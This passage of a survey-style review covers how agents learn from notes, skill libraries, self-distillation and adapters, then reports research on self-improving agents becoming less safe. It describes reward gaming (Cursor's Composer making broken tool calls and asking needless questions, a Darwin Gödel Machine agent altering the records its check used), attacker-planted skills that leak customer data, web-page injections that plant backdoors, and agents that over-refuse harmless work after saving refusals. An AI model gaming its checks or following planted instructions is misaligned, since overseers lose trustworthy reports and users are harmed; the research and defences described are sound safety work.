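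At Qwen's listed price of $0.02 per million tokens, rereading 89,000 tokens of notes adds about $0.0018 to a request. Training Qwen cost $1,182 in computing time and $71 for the teacher's answers, enough to pay for rereading the notes in about 700,000 requests. The comparison leaves out the cost of writing the notes and of running the trained model. But for an agent that handles a few thousand requests, rereading would clearly be cheaper, and for familiar rules it would work about as well.

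Notes could in principle have helped with the new puzzles. A library of 160 basic grid functions generates all of the stream's rules, and Lenton and colleagues expected the same functions to be useful on the unfamiliar puzzles. They told GLM to save small, reusable functions. GLM followed the wording of the instruction, saving 75 functions and loading the shared file in all 25 of its programs, but it still kept one program per rule. Of the 25 programs, 21 just called a complete solution stored in that file, and only one function was used by two programs.

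GLM then received the real building blocks, 131 functions in all. It used them in fewer than a tenth of the puzzles and saved nothing measurable. Part of the reason is that demonstrations made up most of its spending, and knowing the functions doesn't reveal which rule applies. The result shows that giving a model the right text isn't enough to make it change how it works. It doesn't show that a library of general functions is useless, since GLM hardly tried it.

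### What weight training added

To train Qwen, Lenton and colleagues let it play and asked GLM what it would have done at each point Qwen reached. They then trained a small set of added weights on 21,047 of GLM's replies to make Qwen answer as GLM had. Afterward, Qwen solved 49% of new puzzles, up from 19%, and used 60.4% of its budget, down from 84.7%, so the share saved was 0.29.

Experience from more users helped. With two users, each bringing 25 different rules, the saving on new puzzles rose to 0.40. With four it was 0.39, but the training procedure had made poor use of the extra data. Retraining from scratch on all the data from the four users raised it to 0.46. The trained model didn't measurably forget the rules it had practiced longest ago, which is expected because every round of training included all earlier games.

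Part of the 0.29 saving came from learning to use the harness. Untrained Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in prime-agent but 31 in a plain loop without tools. In the harness, about two-thirds of its test puzzles ended because the software couldn't read its reply. After training, 42% of new puzzles ended this way. Without a harness, untrained Qwen used about 73% of its budget on the new puzzles. Against that baseline, the trained model's saving would be roughly 0.17 instead of 0.29. The trained model still solved far more puzzles than the untrained model did in either setting, so it also learned something about the puzzles themselves.

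Written instructions provided some of the gain without training. While teaching, GLM had read a page of playing rules and advice on how to approach a puzzle. Giving that page to untrained Qwen saved 0.09 on new puzzles, nearly a third of what training saved. People wrote the page, so this doesn't show an agent learning from its own notes, but it is evidence that text can sometimes improve a model's performance on unfamiliar work.

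The comparison between notes and weights is also uneven, because the weight learner had far more teaching to learn from. GLM's replies came to 21.3 million tokens, about 240 times as much text as all the files it left for Qwen, and they covered the exact situations in which Qwen had gone wrong. The replies would not have fit in any context available to Qwen, which supports Patel's point about compression.

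Lenton and colleagues trained only this one small model, on the easiest of their three sets of puzzles. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 set, they tried notes and programs with a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The program library saved 0.92 on familiar rules and expert guidance saved 0.66, but neither saved anything measurable on new rules. They did not train any weights in that test, so it's unknown whether training would keep its advantage with a stronger model.

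The trained agent also depended on a better one, GLM, which solved 94% of the new puzzles in the same harness. Most frontier agents have no such teacher. When Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen only on whether it had won, it stalled after a few early successes because it won too rarely to learn much. They also tried a form of self-distillation, in which Qwen saw GLM's move and was trained to act as if it had known it. Qwen often treated the suggestion as a move it had already made, and it played worse than before.

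## Can the lessons be moved into the model's weights?

In Continual-ARC, the model that learned through its weights had a stronger model to copy. An agent without one can use its own notes as a partial substitute. A model often answers better with useful notes in its context than without them, so it can be trained to behave without the notes as it does with them. This is called distillation into weights. If the training works, the software can drop the notes.

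### How a model learns its own notes

Training repeats four steps:

1. The software picks a question that the notes help to answer, such as whether the shop will refund a kettle after 40 days.
2. The student, which is the model without the notes, writes an answer.
3. The teacher, which is the same model with the notes in its context, goes through the student's answer and calculates at each point how likely every possible next token is.
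4. The training procedure adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Remember*, use this one:

loss(θ) = average over q and y of Σ over i of KL(p₀(· | q, M, y before i) ‖ p_θ(· | q, y before i))

Here q is the question, M the notes, y the student's answer and i a position in that answer. The teacher p₀ keeps its original weights, and the student p_θ has the weights θ that training changes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

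KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ over tokens v of P(v) × ln(P(v)/Q(v))

Suppose the answer to the kettle question can begin only with "No" or "Yes". The teacher, whose input includes the 30-day rule, gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

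It matters that the student trains on answers it wrote itself, which researchers call "on-policy" training. A student that only copies the teacher's answers isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes, and one early slip can lead it into text unlike any it has trained on. When Fang and colleagues trained a student by copying, it fell into repeating itself.

Most of these methods don't change the original weights. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which, as *LoRA-Patch* (2026) describes it, freezes the original weights and trains an addition to selected layers:

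W_new = W + BA

W is one of the model's weight tables, and B and A are two much thinner tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. The pairs of thin tables make up an adapter, a file that the software can load onto the model or remove.

### Learning facts

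Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles to teach a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. After self-distillation, the model got every detail right on 89% of questions, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, and 9% after training on the articles themselves. Without this additional training, a model that always received the right article scored 91%.

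The gap was wider on indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, where self-distillation reached 98% and fine-tuning 80%. So the self-distilled model could use the facts it had learned in ways the training questions hadn't covered. Self-distillation took about four times as long as fine-tuning. It also depends on how well the model learns from its context. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with fine-tuning, while a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better.

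Fang and colleagues applied the idea to an assistant's memory of its users. They trained one adapter for each of eight users in HaluMem, a benchmark of long conversations, and updated it after every session. With only the question in context, the adapters answered 59.9% of new questions correctly. Retrieving stored notes gave 47.8%, and loading as many notes as would fit gave 51.9%. Fine-tuning on the same material gave 36.9%, so earlier disappointing results may be due more to the training method than to the limits of storing facts in weights.

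But when Fang and colleagues repeated the questions 80 sessions later, the adapters' accuracy had fallen to 32.4%, while retrieval's had fallen only to 40.1%. Retrieval was already more accurate after roughly 20 sessions. Rehearsing old answers helped the adapters keep old facts, but it also retaught them ones that had since changed.

The adapters also had trouble recognizing what they had never learned. An agent can search its notes for a salary and find none, but a model can't search its weights that way, and some adapters invented specific salaries. Without training on questions with no known answer, correct refusals fell from 88% to 1%. The best system used both kinds of memory. It checked each of the adapter's answers against the stored notes and, if the notes didn't support it, had the original model answer from them instead. This raised accuracy to 66.1%.

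### A model that writes its own training data

Moving lessons into the weights requires turning the raw material into training examples, and the form of those examples makes a large difference. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, which trains the model to write its own examples. The model reads a passage and lists the passage's implications, the software trains an adapter on them, and the updated model answers questions without seeing the passage. An outer loop of reinforcement learning then rewards the lists that led to the best answers. The table gives accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

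| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's implications, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The small model learned to write better study material for itself than a much larger model wrote for it. SEAL changes the weights and also improves f, the procedure in the update rule that produces the changes.

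In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model chose the settings for its own training on ARC puzzles. After reinforcement learning, 29 of its 40 attempts led to a correct answer, compared with 8 before. Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, so the result shows that it learned to choose settings but doesn't show that it could solve ARC puzzles in general.

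SEAL is slow because it has to train and test a model to score each list, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds with 50 passages and five lists per passage would take four to six hours if the lists were scored one after another. SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage.

### Turning failures into adapters

Self-Direction trains an agent's lessons from failed tasks into adapters. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, tested it mainly with Qwen3.6-27B. After a failure, the agent goes through these steps:

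1. It looks for an adapter from a similar earlier task. If it finds one, it skips to step 4.
2. It reads the record of the failed run and writes up to 24 short examples of what to do instead.
3. The software trains an adapter on these examples. This takes about 1.5 minutes on one high-end chip, and the adapter takes up about 85 megabytes.
4. The agent tries the task again with the adapter loaded.
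5. If it fails again, the software removes the adapter and the agent makes a last attempt, knowing only that an earlier one failed.

Success rose from 38.8% to 55.8% on GAIA, from 51.7% to 65.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 64.4% to 73.3% on Claw-Eval, a set of office tasks with email, calendars and other tools. Much of the gain came from extra attempts. On GAIA, three independent attempts by the original agent solved 49.7% of tasks at least once, so the lessons added about six points beyond retrying alone. The original agent also needed six attempts per task to match a result that Self-Direction reached with 2.1 on average. Putting the same reflections in the context instead of the weights gave 45.5%.

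Kansal and colleagues then gave the agent three more encounters with each of 185 tasks it had failed, with up to two attempts per encounter. It solved 35 of the tasks in all three encounters with adapters, and 18 without them. The lessons also carried over to new tasks. Adapters from easy GAIA questions raised the number of harder questions solved from 35 to 44 out of 86, while a second attempt without adapters would have raised it only to about 37.

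However, the agent always makes its first attempt without an adapter, and loads one only after something has detected a failure. This protects its existing abilities, but it means the lesson helps the agent recover from a mistake rather than avoid it. A refund agent built this way would pay the late claim first and load the lesson afterward.

An adapter can also learn improvements made to a harness. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), training an adapter on runs from an improved harness raised scores on unseen tasks by 0.126 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.131 for a 9-billion-parameter one, even with the original harness. With the improved harness, the adapter added 0.082 for the smaller model but almost nothing for the larger one, which suggests that the larger model's adapter had learned mostly what the harness already supplied.

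### What the model forgets

A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training it on one task can damage its performance on others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Older remedies mix old examples into the new training, penalize changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or give each task its own weights. Self-Direction takes the last approach, using adapters that can't overwrite one another. But the agent has to choose the right adapter, and it performed worse with a mismatched one than with none.

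Training the model on its own answers, called self-distillation, is a newer remedy. A model that copies someone else's answers has to learn their wording and habits along with the content, whereas its own answers are already close to what it would say. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the difference on a tool-use task. The teacher, which had a worked example in its context, diverged from the original model by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the examples. They then trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical questions in turn. With self-distillation, it learned each task and kept the earlier ones, while with fine-tuning, its score on each task dropped as soon as training on the next began.

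*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported a much worse result with a related form of self-distillation, used over four stages of training in mathematics, science, tool use and coding. The model learned quickly at first, reaching 56.4% on competition mathematics, compared with 44.7% for the reinforcement learning method GRPO. By the end, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, barely above where it started, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. With GRPO, the model finished above its starting level in every category.

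The teacher may explain part of the disagreement. In one version, Wang and colleagues moved the teacher's weights 5% of the way toward the student's at every step, and the model's scores fell to near zero after the third stage. A teacher that learns from its student can pick up the student's errors and teach them back. Fang and colleagues saw a similar decline when each session's student became the next session's teacher, and using a fixed teacher improved accuracy by about 14 points. But a fixed teacher also produced the 9.9% above, so fixing the teacher isn't enough. By contrast, *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) reports that Shenfeld and colleagues' method held up over long sequences of tasks.

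Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, changed the teacher while keeping the distillation method the same. They trained models on mathematics and measured the effect on seven other kinds of test. These are the changes for Qwen3-8B, in percentage points:

| Training method | Mathematics | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on written solutions | +16.00 | −2.83 |
| Reinforcement learning | +14.07 | +0.75 |
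| Distillation from the fine-tuned model | +13.02 | −4.14 |
| Distillation from the reinforcement-learned model | +14.16 | +0.75 |
| Self-distillation with the solution in context | −3.01 | −0.05 |

In the last three rows, every student trained on its own answers, but only one forgot a good deal. Training on its own answers therefore doesn't protect a model if the teacher passes on habits that harm other work. The last method is the closest to learning from notes, and it preserved old abilities but taught the student nothing new. The models hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, which may have made them poor at using a solution placed in their context.

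### Training an agent to use its notes

Training can also improve how an agent handles its notes and leave the lessons themselves as text. Yang, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLMASTER*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to manage a library of skills. After each task, the agent must add a skill, revise one or leave the library alone. To score an edit, the software runs four related tasks with the old library and again with the new one. A failed run scores 0, and a successful one scores

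1 + (M − steps)/M

where M is the maximum number of steps. The reward for the edit is

average change + 0.3 × (tasks improved − tasks worsened)/4

Suppose M is 50. With the new skill, the agent solves a task it used to fail in 20 steps, raising the score for that task from 0 to 1.6. Another task now takes 30 steps instead of 25, lowering the score from 1.5 to 1.4. Scores on the other two tasks don't change. The average change is 1.5/4, or 0.375, and the second term is zero because one task improved and one got worse. The reward serves as both an acceptance test and a training signal. Because it is positive here, the edit stays and training makes the agent more likely to propose similar edits.

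The trained agent succeeded on 98.7% of ALFWorld tasks and 82.0% of tasks on WebShop, a shopping benchmark. SkillRL, a similar method in which a separate model writes the skills, reached 89.9% and 72.7%. On questions that require searching, the two methods scored almost the same, 48.0% and 47.1%. Yang and colleagues had first trained the agent on examples written by Claude and given it a set of existing skills.

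In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), Engram, a company that works on memory for agents, trained models only to read notes. One set of models wrote notes about a large collection of files, and Engram then used reinforcement learning to train another model to answer questions with them. The reward combined accuracy with a penalty for cost. Engram tested this on the files of an invented law firm, the database of an invented office-supplies business and its own internal documents. Engram reports that training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points over the same model with the same notes and an optimized prompt, and that the training cost 5% to 30% as much as building the notes.

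The trained model still beat the untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes. That suggests it had learned more about how to use notes, such as when to check the original files, than about what these notes contained. If so, the approach could help agents like those Zhao and colleagues studied, which largely ignored their own lessons. Facts that change often can stay in text, where they are easy to edit, and the model needs retraining only occasionally.

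### Why providers don't retrain a model for each user

Goedecke says in *What's so hard about continuous learning?* that the mechanics are simple, because a provider could keep feeding new conversations into its existing training process. The hard part is doing this automatically without making the model worse, since training runs can fail or get stuck, and people monitor them and step in. Goedecke adds that fine-tuning a model on a company's code hasn't reliably taught it how that code works. Better training methods might help, since fine-tuning did much worse than self-distillation in tests by Fang and colleagues, but understanding a large program takes more than recalling facts about it.

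Serving separate models is also expensive. Providers keep costs down by processing many users' requests together on one set of weights, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that separate weights for each user would undo this saving. Small adapters reduce the problem but don't remove it. Adapters of 85 megabytes each for a million users would take up 85 terabytes, and each would need its own training. Fang and colleagues trained on 1,800 sampled answers after every session. They estimate that an adapter saves tokens overall after about 600 questions compared with rereading a user's whole history, but only after something like 100,000 compared with retrieval. The estimate leaves out the computing time for the distillation itself.

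A provider could instead train one shared model on everyone's conversations, but then one customer's information might appear in another's answers. The HaluMem adapters recalled personal facts without notes in the prompt, which is useful to the person concerned but leaks their information if anyone else can query the model. Separate adapters for each customer avoid this, but the provider must serve each one separately.

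Learning from users also gives attackers a way to manipulate the agent. A web page with hidden instructions can mislead an agent while it reads the page. Goedecke warns that if the page enters the training data, it could plant a hidden behavior that takes effect much later, for instance once the agent has access to payments. Adapters can contain such backdoors too, and *LoRA-Patch* defends against them.

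Updating a model's weights after release also complicates safety testing, because developers test a model before release on the assumption that it will stay the same. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warned in January 2026 that if models keep learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore". Repeating the full set of tests for every user's model after every update would be impractical.

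Unlike notes, which work with any model, an adapter fits only the model it was trained on, so a customer who upgrades to a better model may have to start again. Another reason to keep the original records is that the provider could use them to train a new adapter.

### Models that already learn from use

Google researchers have built models whose weights change while they process text. Titans adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when the text is unexpected, while the main model stays fixed. Its successor, Hope, has parts that update at different speeds, so some adapt quickly while others hold older knowledge. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that such techniques will reach the leading models soon. However, the largest versions of Titans and Hope trained from scratch had only 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher, told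 an investor that the work might be enough for continual learning, "but I doubt that". Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the publication Transformer that the work probably just makes models forget a little less, and that people still have to prepare the training data.

The documented examples in commercial products frequently retrain one shared model. One is Tab, Cursor's model for predicting edits. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how each accepted or rejected Tab suggestion serves as a reward signal. Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, its programming agent. According to a daily.dev summary of the company's post, Cursor derives rewards from billions of tokens of real use and releases a new version every five hours. For Composer 1.5, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied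 follow-up messages.

These gains are small, and the model also learned to earn rewards without doing better work. It made broken tool calls, which avoided the penalty for a bad edit, and put off difficult edits by asking unnecessary questions. A fixed test suite might have missed both behaviors, because they depended on how Cursor scored real conversations.

Cursor gets feedback on Composer's edits within an hour, and expects feedback to become rarer but more informative as agents take on longer tasks and users judge the finished result. It is also exploring versions of Composer for single organizations. Serving separate weights for each organization would again add cost, but a company with thousands of programmers could spread that cost over far more requests than one person makes.

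## Can an agent become less safe by improving itself?

Cursor's programming agent learned to game its rewards through updates to its weights, but an agent can also become less safe while its weights stay fixed. Changes to its notes, skills or code may lead the same model to comply with requests it used to refuse, or to cause harm while carrying out an ordinary request. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for cases where a self-improving agent becomes less safe through the changes it makes to itself.

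An agent can become less safe by saving a harmful step from a run that succeeded, by improving its score on a flawed measure, or by learning from material that an outsider planted. Some experiments test how often the agent complies with harmful requests, while others test how often it does something harmful when given a harmless request. An agent can do worse on one kind of test and not the other, which explains some results that seem to conflict.

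### Harmless practice and harmful requests

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and distill its strategies into text. They then asked it to write harmful programs. Adding the strategies to the agent's context lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests for which it produced a working harmful program from 0.6% to 20.6%. Instructing the agent to treat the strategies as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, reversing about a quarter of the drop.

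*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test with seven models. The agents learned only from harmless tasks, using Agent Workflow Memory or ReasoningBank, and then received harmful requests on two sets of web tasks and one of simulated household tasks. The table gives the share of harmful requests that four of the models carried out before and after learning with Agent Workflow Memory.

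| Model | Web tasks (BrowserART) | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

The rate rose for all seven models on all three sets of tasks. Luck is very unlikely to explain 21 increases out of 21, though it could explain some of the smaller ones, such as Claude's six points on the web tasks.

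The likely cause is that a record of a successful run contains the steps to follow but almost nothing about when to stop. For example, saved instructions for lighting a stove become dangerous when someone asks the agent to start a fire. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which saved experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved either general procedures or steps that were dangerous only in the new setting. In 18% to 39% of the cases on the household tasks, however, the saved examples had taught the agent the right output format, so it could now finish a harmful task that it had previously botched. These cases are less worrying because they don't necessarily show that the agent had become more willing to comply.

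Loading more lessons at once made the agents comply more often, but longer prompts alone could have caused that. To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's compliance rate on the web tasks had risen from 37% to 51% with ReasoningBank's lessons, but was 38% with the extra instructions. They conclude that the content of the lessons is responsible. The test rules out length, but it also removed the block of advice. Several of the same researchers had found earlier that agents often respond about as well to garbled lessons as to real ones, so the presence of such a block, whatever its content, may explain part of the effect.

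A working agent will also receive some harmful requests. When the agents saved runs in which they had carried out such requests, they complied more and more often. Saving refusals largely stopped the rise, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. An agent that learns from its refusals can start refusing harmless requests too.

### Carrying harm into ordinary work

In these tests, someone still had to ask for something harmful. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a saved skill can cause harm without a harmful request. Suppose a customer persuades the refund agent to send order details to an outside address while issuing a refund. The refund goes through, so the agent saves the whole procedure as a skill. A month later, an employee requests a routine refund, and the agent uses the skill and sends another customer's details outside the shop.

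The benchmark has 525 tasks, divided into 25 episodes of 21. Each episode runs as follows:

1. The agent attempts three harmful tasks written by an attacker, and a skill-learning method updates the library.
2. It attempts three related but harmless tasks, and the method updates the library again.
3. These two steps repeat until the agent has attempted nine tasks of each kind.
4. In a new session, the agent attempts three more harmless tasks with the final library and no further updates.

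Before each task, the software deletes the conversation, files and running processes from the previous task and keeps only the skill library. Mao and colleagues had already confirmed in a reference run that an agent with the original library did no harm on the harmless tasks. If an agent later causes harm on those tasks, the library is the likely cause.

For the harm to carry over, the agent has to write an unsafe skill, retrieve it for a later task, and follow it. Mao and colleagues measured these steps separately. A model scored each saved skill from 1 to 5 for how unsafe its content was, and a score of 3 or more counted as unsafe. The software recorded which skills the agent retrieved, and another model judged whether the run had caused harm. Let L₀ be the library at the start and L₇ the one in the new session. An episode shows what they call skill misevolution if L₇ contains an unsafe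 skill and, for some task q in the new session, the agent retrieves an unsafe skill and

harm(q, L₇) > harm(q, L₀)

They tested five learning methods on each of four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw), plus the method built into Hermes, for 21 combinations in all. Every agent ran on MiniMax-M2.7, so the differences between Claude Code and Codex in this experiment come from their harnesses, not from Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

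Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, retrieved them in the new session in 19, and caused harm there in 15. On average, the agents caused harm in 13.1% of the new session's tasks. When Mao and colleagues replaced the attacker's tasks with harmless ones, this fell to 1.5%, while the agents completed about as much of their legitimate work. This is the experiment's best evidence that the harm came from the attacker's tasks and not from learning skills in itself.

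The 15 combinations varied widely in how often they caused harm. OpenClaw with a method called SkillClaw caused harm in one of 75 tasks, no more than OpenClaw did without any learning. With another method, EvoSkill, every agent caused harm in 25% to 31% of tasks. A second judge, using a different model, counted 14 combinations instead of 15.

EvoSkill's feedback may explain why it did so badly. It learns from failures, and this experiment counted a harmful task as a failure if the agent did not carry out the harm, so each refusal became a problem to fix. On Claude Code, the agent carried out 80.4% of harmful tasks during the learning phase with EvoSkill, compared with 56.0% without any learning. A user annoyed by a refusal could give a real agent the same signal. Still, if this explanation is right, the worst results came partly from a flawed measure of success and not only from copying what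 had worked.

The scores for unsafe skills also appear to have missed some of the danger. On Codex with EvoSkill, in 13.3% of the new session's tasks the agent retrieved a skill rated unsafe, but it caused harm in at least 25%. So in many of the harmful runs, the judge had rated none of the loaded skills unsafe. A defense that inspects skills one by one could miss the same cases.

Mao and colleagues built the benchmark from three patterns of failure. They found these by searching for pairs of tasks in which a harmful run produced an unsafe skill or made a harmless task go wrong, and they kept only the patterns they could reproduce. The percentages therefore show what can happen under unfavorable conditions, and failures are probably less common in ordinary use.

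Ranking learning methods by their usefulness would not have exposed the problem. During the learning phase, agents completed more of the harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and carried out more of the harmful tasks in 17. A skill can contain a good workflow with one harmful step, and agents then complete more tasks of both kinds.

### SafeEvolve and what it costs

The defense that Mao and colleagues propose, SafeEvolve, checks a skill both when the agent saves it and when the agent reuses it:

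1. A model reads the new skill and its history, gives it a risk score between 0 and 1, and marks the unsafe passages.
2. A second model call deletes those passages or narrows a rule that is too general. It may not add any text.
3. If the edited skill still loads and has a lower risk score, the software saves it in place of the original. Otherwise it saves the original with its risk score attached.
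4. For each later task, the software ranks the skills by estimated usefulness minus risk.
5. If a task ends in harm, this counts against every skill the agent had loaded. The software retires a skill after enough harmful outcomes, or if its risk is too high or its usefulness too low.

For example, a skill with a usefulness of 0.7 and a risk of 0.6 gets a rank of 0.1. The software prefers a skill with a usefulness of 0.4 and a risk of 0.1, because its rank is 0.3. In the refund example, the second step would ideally delete only the line about the outside address from the procedure.

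Mao and colleagues tested SafeEvolve only on OpenClaw, with two learning methods, EvoSkill and AutoSkill. The figures below cover 150 tasks in new sessions, 75 for each method.

| Defense | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
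| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, using only usefulness | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |

SafeEvolve cut the rate of harm from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agent also completed 12.7 percentage points fewer tasks. SafeEvolve-UP, a variant that replays harmless tasks before accepting a repaired skill, recovered most of that loss. With SecureClaw, an existing tool that applies fixed security rules to OpenClaw, the agent did harm in only one more task out of 150 than with SafeEvolve, and it completed far more work. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer SafeEvolve for an agent that has to be useful. SafeEvolve's clearest advantage is keeping unsafe skills from being loaded, which could matter more in runs longer than three tasks.

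As the last row of the table shows, the same controls still cut the number of harmful tasks from 32 to 12 without any information about safety. SafeEvolve cut it to 6. Most of the benefit may therefore come from editing and discarding skills that don't help, and a smaller part from looking for danger.

Retiring skills accounts for much of the lost usefulness. Without retirement, the agent completed 91 of the 150 tasks instead of 61, and caused harm in 8 instead of 6. The deletion step looks more worthwhile, because removing it raised the number of tasks in which the agent caused harm from 6 to 11 and the number completed only from 61 to 67.

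SafeEvolve does little to stop the agent from following direct requests for harm. During the learning phase, OpenClaw still carried out 66.0% of the harmful tasks, compared with 70.4% without the defense. The fifth step also needs a way to recognize a harmful outcome. The shop would not notice that a customer's details had leaked unless it monitored where its agent sends data.

### Improving the score instead of the work

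Reward hacking is behavior that raises the measured score while lowering performance on what people actually want. Suppose the refund shop lets an optimizer choose prompts by customer ratings, with five stars for a refund and one for a refusal. On the 20 old requests, the original prompt averages 5.0. The corrected prompt, which refuses the eight late claims, averages

(12 × 5 + 8 × 1)/20 = 3.4

The optimizer would keep the original prompt and could go on to find one that offers refunds to people who never asked for them.

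The same thing can happen without an optimizer, through the context alone, if the agent's memory holds past runs and their ratings. The model reads that earlier refunds received high ratings and issues another. The new rating goes into memory and strengthens the pattern.

Shao and colleagues tested whether memories of past success can make an agent less safe, using 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They wrote each agent's memories by hand to show a shortcut often earning good feedback, then gave the agent a request for which the shortcut was wrong. In one case, an agent whose earlier patients had responded well to reassurance told someone who had been shot to take deep breaths. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. None of the seven models tested did so without the memories. Telling the models to treat memories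 only as references lowered the average rate of harmful shortcuts from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Because the histories were designed to mislead, those rates don't indicate how often an agent would build up such a history by itself. Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent, running on Qwen2.5-72B, collected its own experience. Its answers to ten test requests stayed about as safe until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. One lucky outcome was apparently enough to cause the drop, and the average of earlier test results would not have predicted it.

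Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, gave GEPA three flawed measures to optimize. The first used multiple-choice questions, half of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and rewarded following the hint. The second rewarded agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user trusted AI. In the third, the model had to build a chain of words and criticize its own answer, and its admissions could sway the grader. GEPA's prompts generally raised the measured score by exploiting the flaw, and performance on the intended task fell.

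Most of these runs told the optimizing model to look for exploits. Biddulph and Carroll added that instruction because the models they used (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) seemed reluctant to suggest any. The experiment therefore tests whether people could find reward hacking afterward, not how often ordinary prompt optimization leads to it. Prompts that led to frequent hacking usually described the strategy in plain language. A model checking for hacking detected it more reliably from these prompts than from the written reasoning of models that had learned the same exploits through reinforcement learning. Deleting the offending instructions reduced the hacking and improved performance on the intended task.

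That repair was easier than it would be in practice because Biddulph and Carroll told the model doing the deletion which exploit to remove. They also chose exploits simple enough to need no reasoning, which puts a monitor that reads reasoning at a disadvantage. In rare cases a prompt caused hacking without describing it. Wahi (2026) similarly argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that people can read a prompt but have difficulty predicting how a small change in its wording will affect behavior.

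Agents that edit their own code can interfere with the tests used to measure them. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop a model from claiming to have used tools that it had not used. One version of the agent soon disobeyed its instructions and changed the records that the check relied on, which got it a perfect score of 2.0 even though it hadn't solved the problem. The best version that didn't game the score got 1.67. Agents gamed the score more often when they could see the checking code.

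*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) traces this weakness to these systems' fixed evaluator and proposes improving the evaluator along with the agent. A new evaluator has to pass a check against known correct results before the system adopts it. Without this check, the agent and its evaluator could drift away from the intended goal together.

An agent can also become less safe by optimizing for a measure that is accurate but doesn't cover safety. Shao and colleagues used a system called AFlow to optimize a coding agent's workflow for its score on ordinary programming problems. The resulting workflow made three independent attempts and had a model pick one. Afterward, the agent refused 5.6% of requests for harmful programs, down from 36.3%, and produced harmful programs for 83.1%, up from 54.4%.

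Nothing in the new workflow mentions safety, but the selection step often preferred a more detailed answer, and a working harmful program has more detail than a refusal or a harmless imitation. If each attempt had a 54.4% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three was harmful would be

1 − (1 − 0.544)³ ≈ 0.91

The attempts are not really independent, since some requests are easier to refuse than others. But the calculation still shows how picking the best of several attempts can turn an occasional lapse into a regular one. Adding a safety instruction to the selection step lowered the harmful share only to 77.5%.

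### Lessons planted by an outsider

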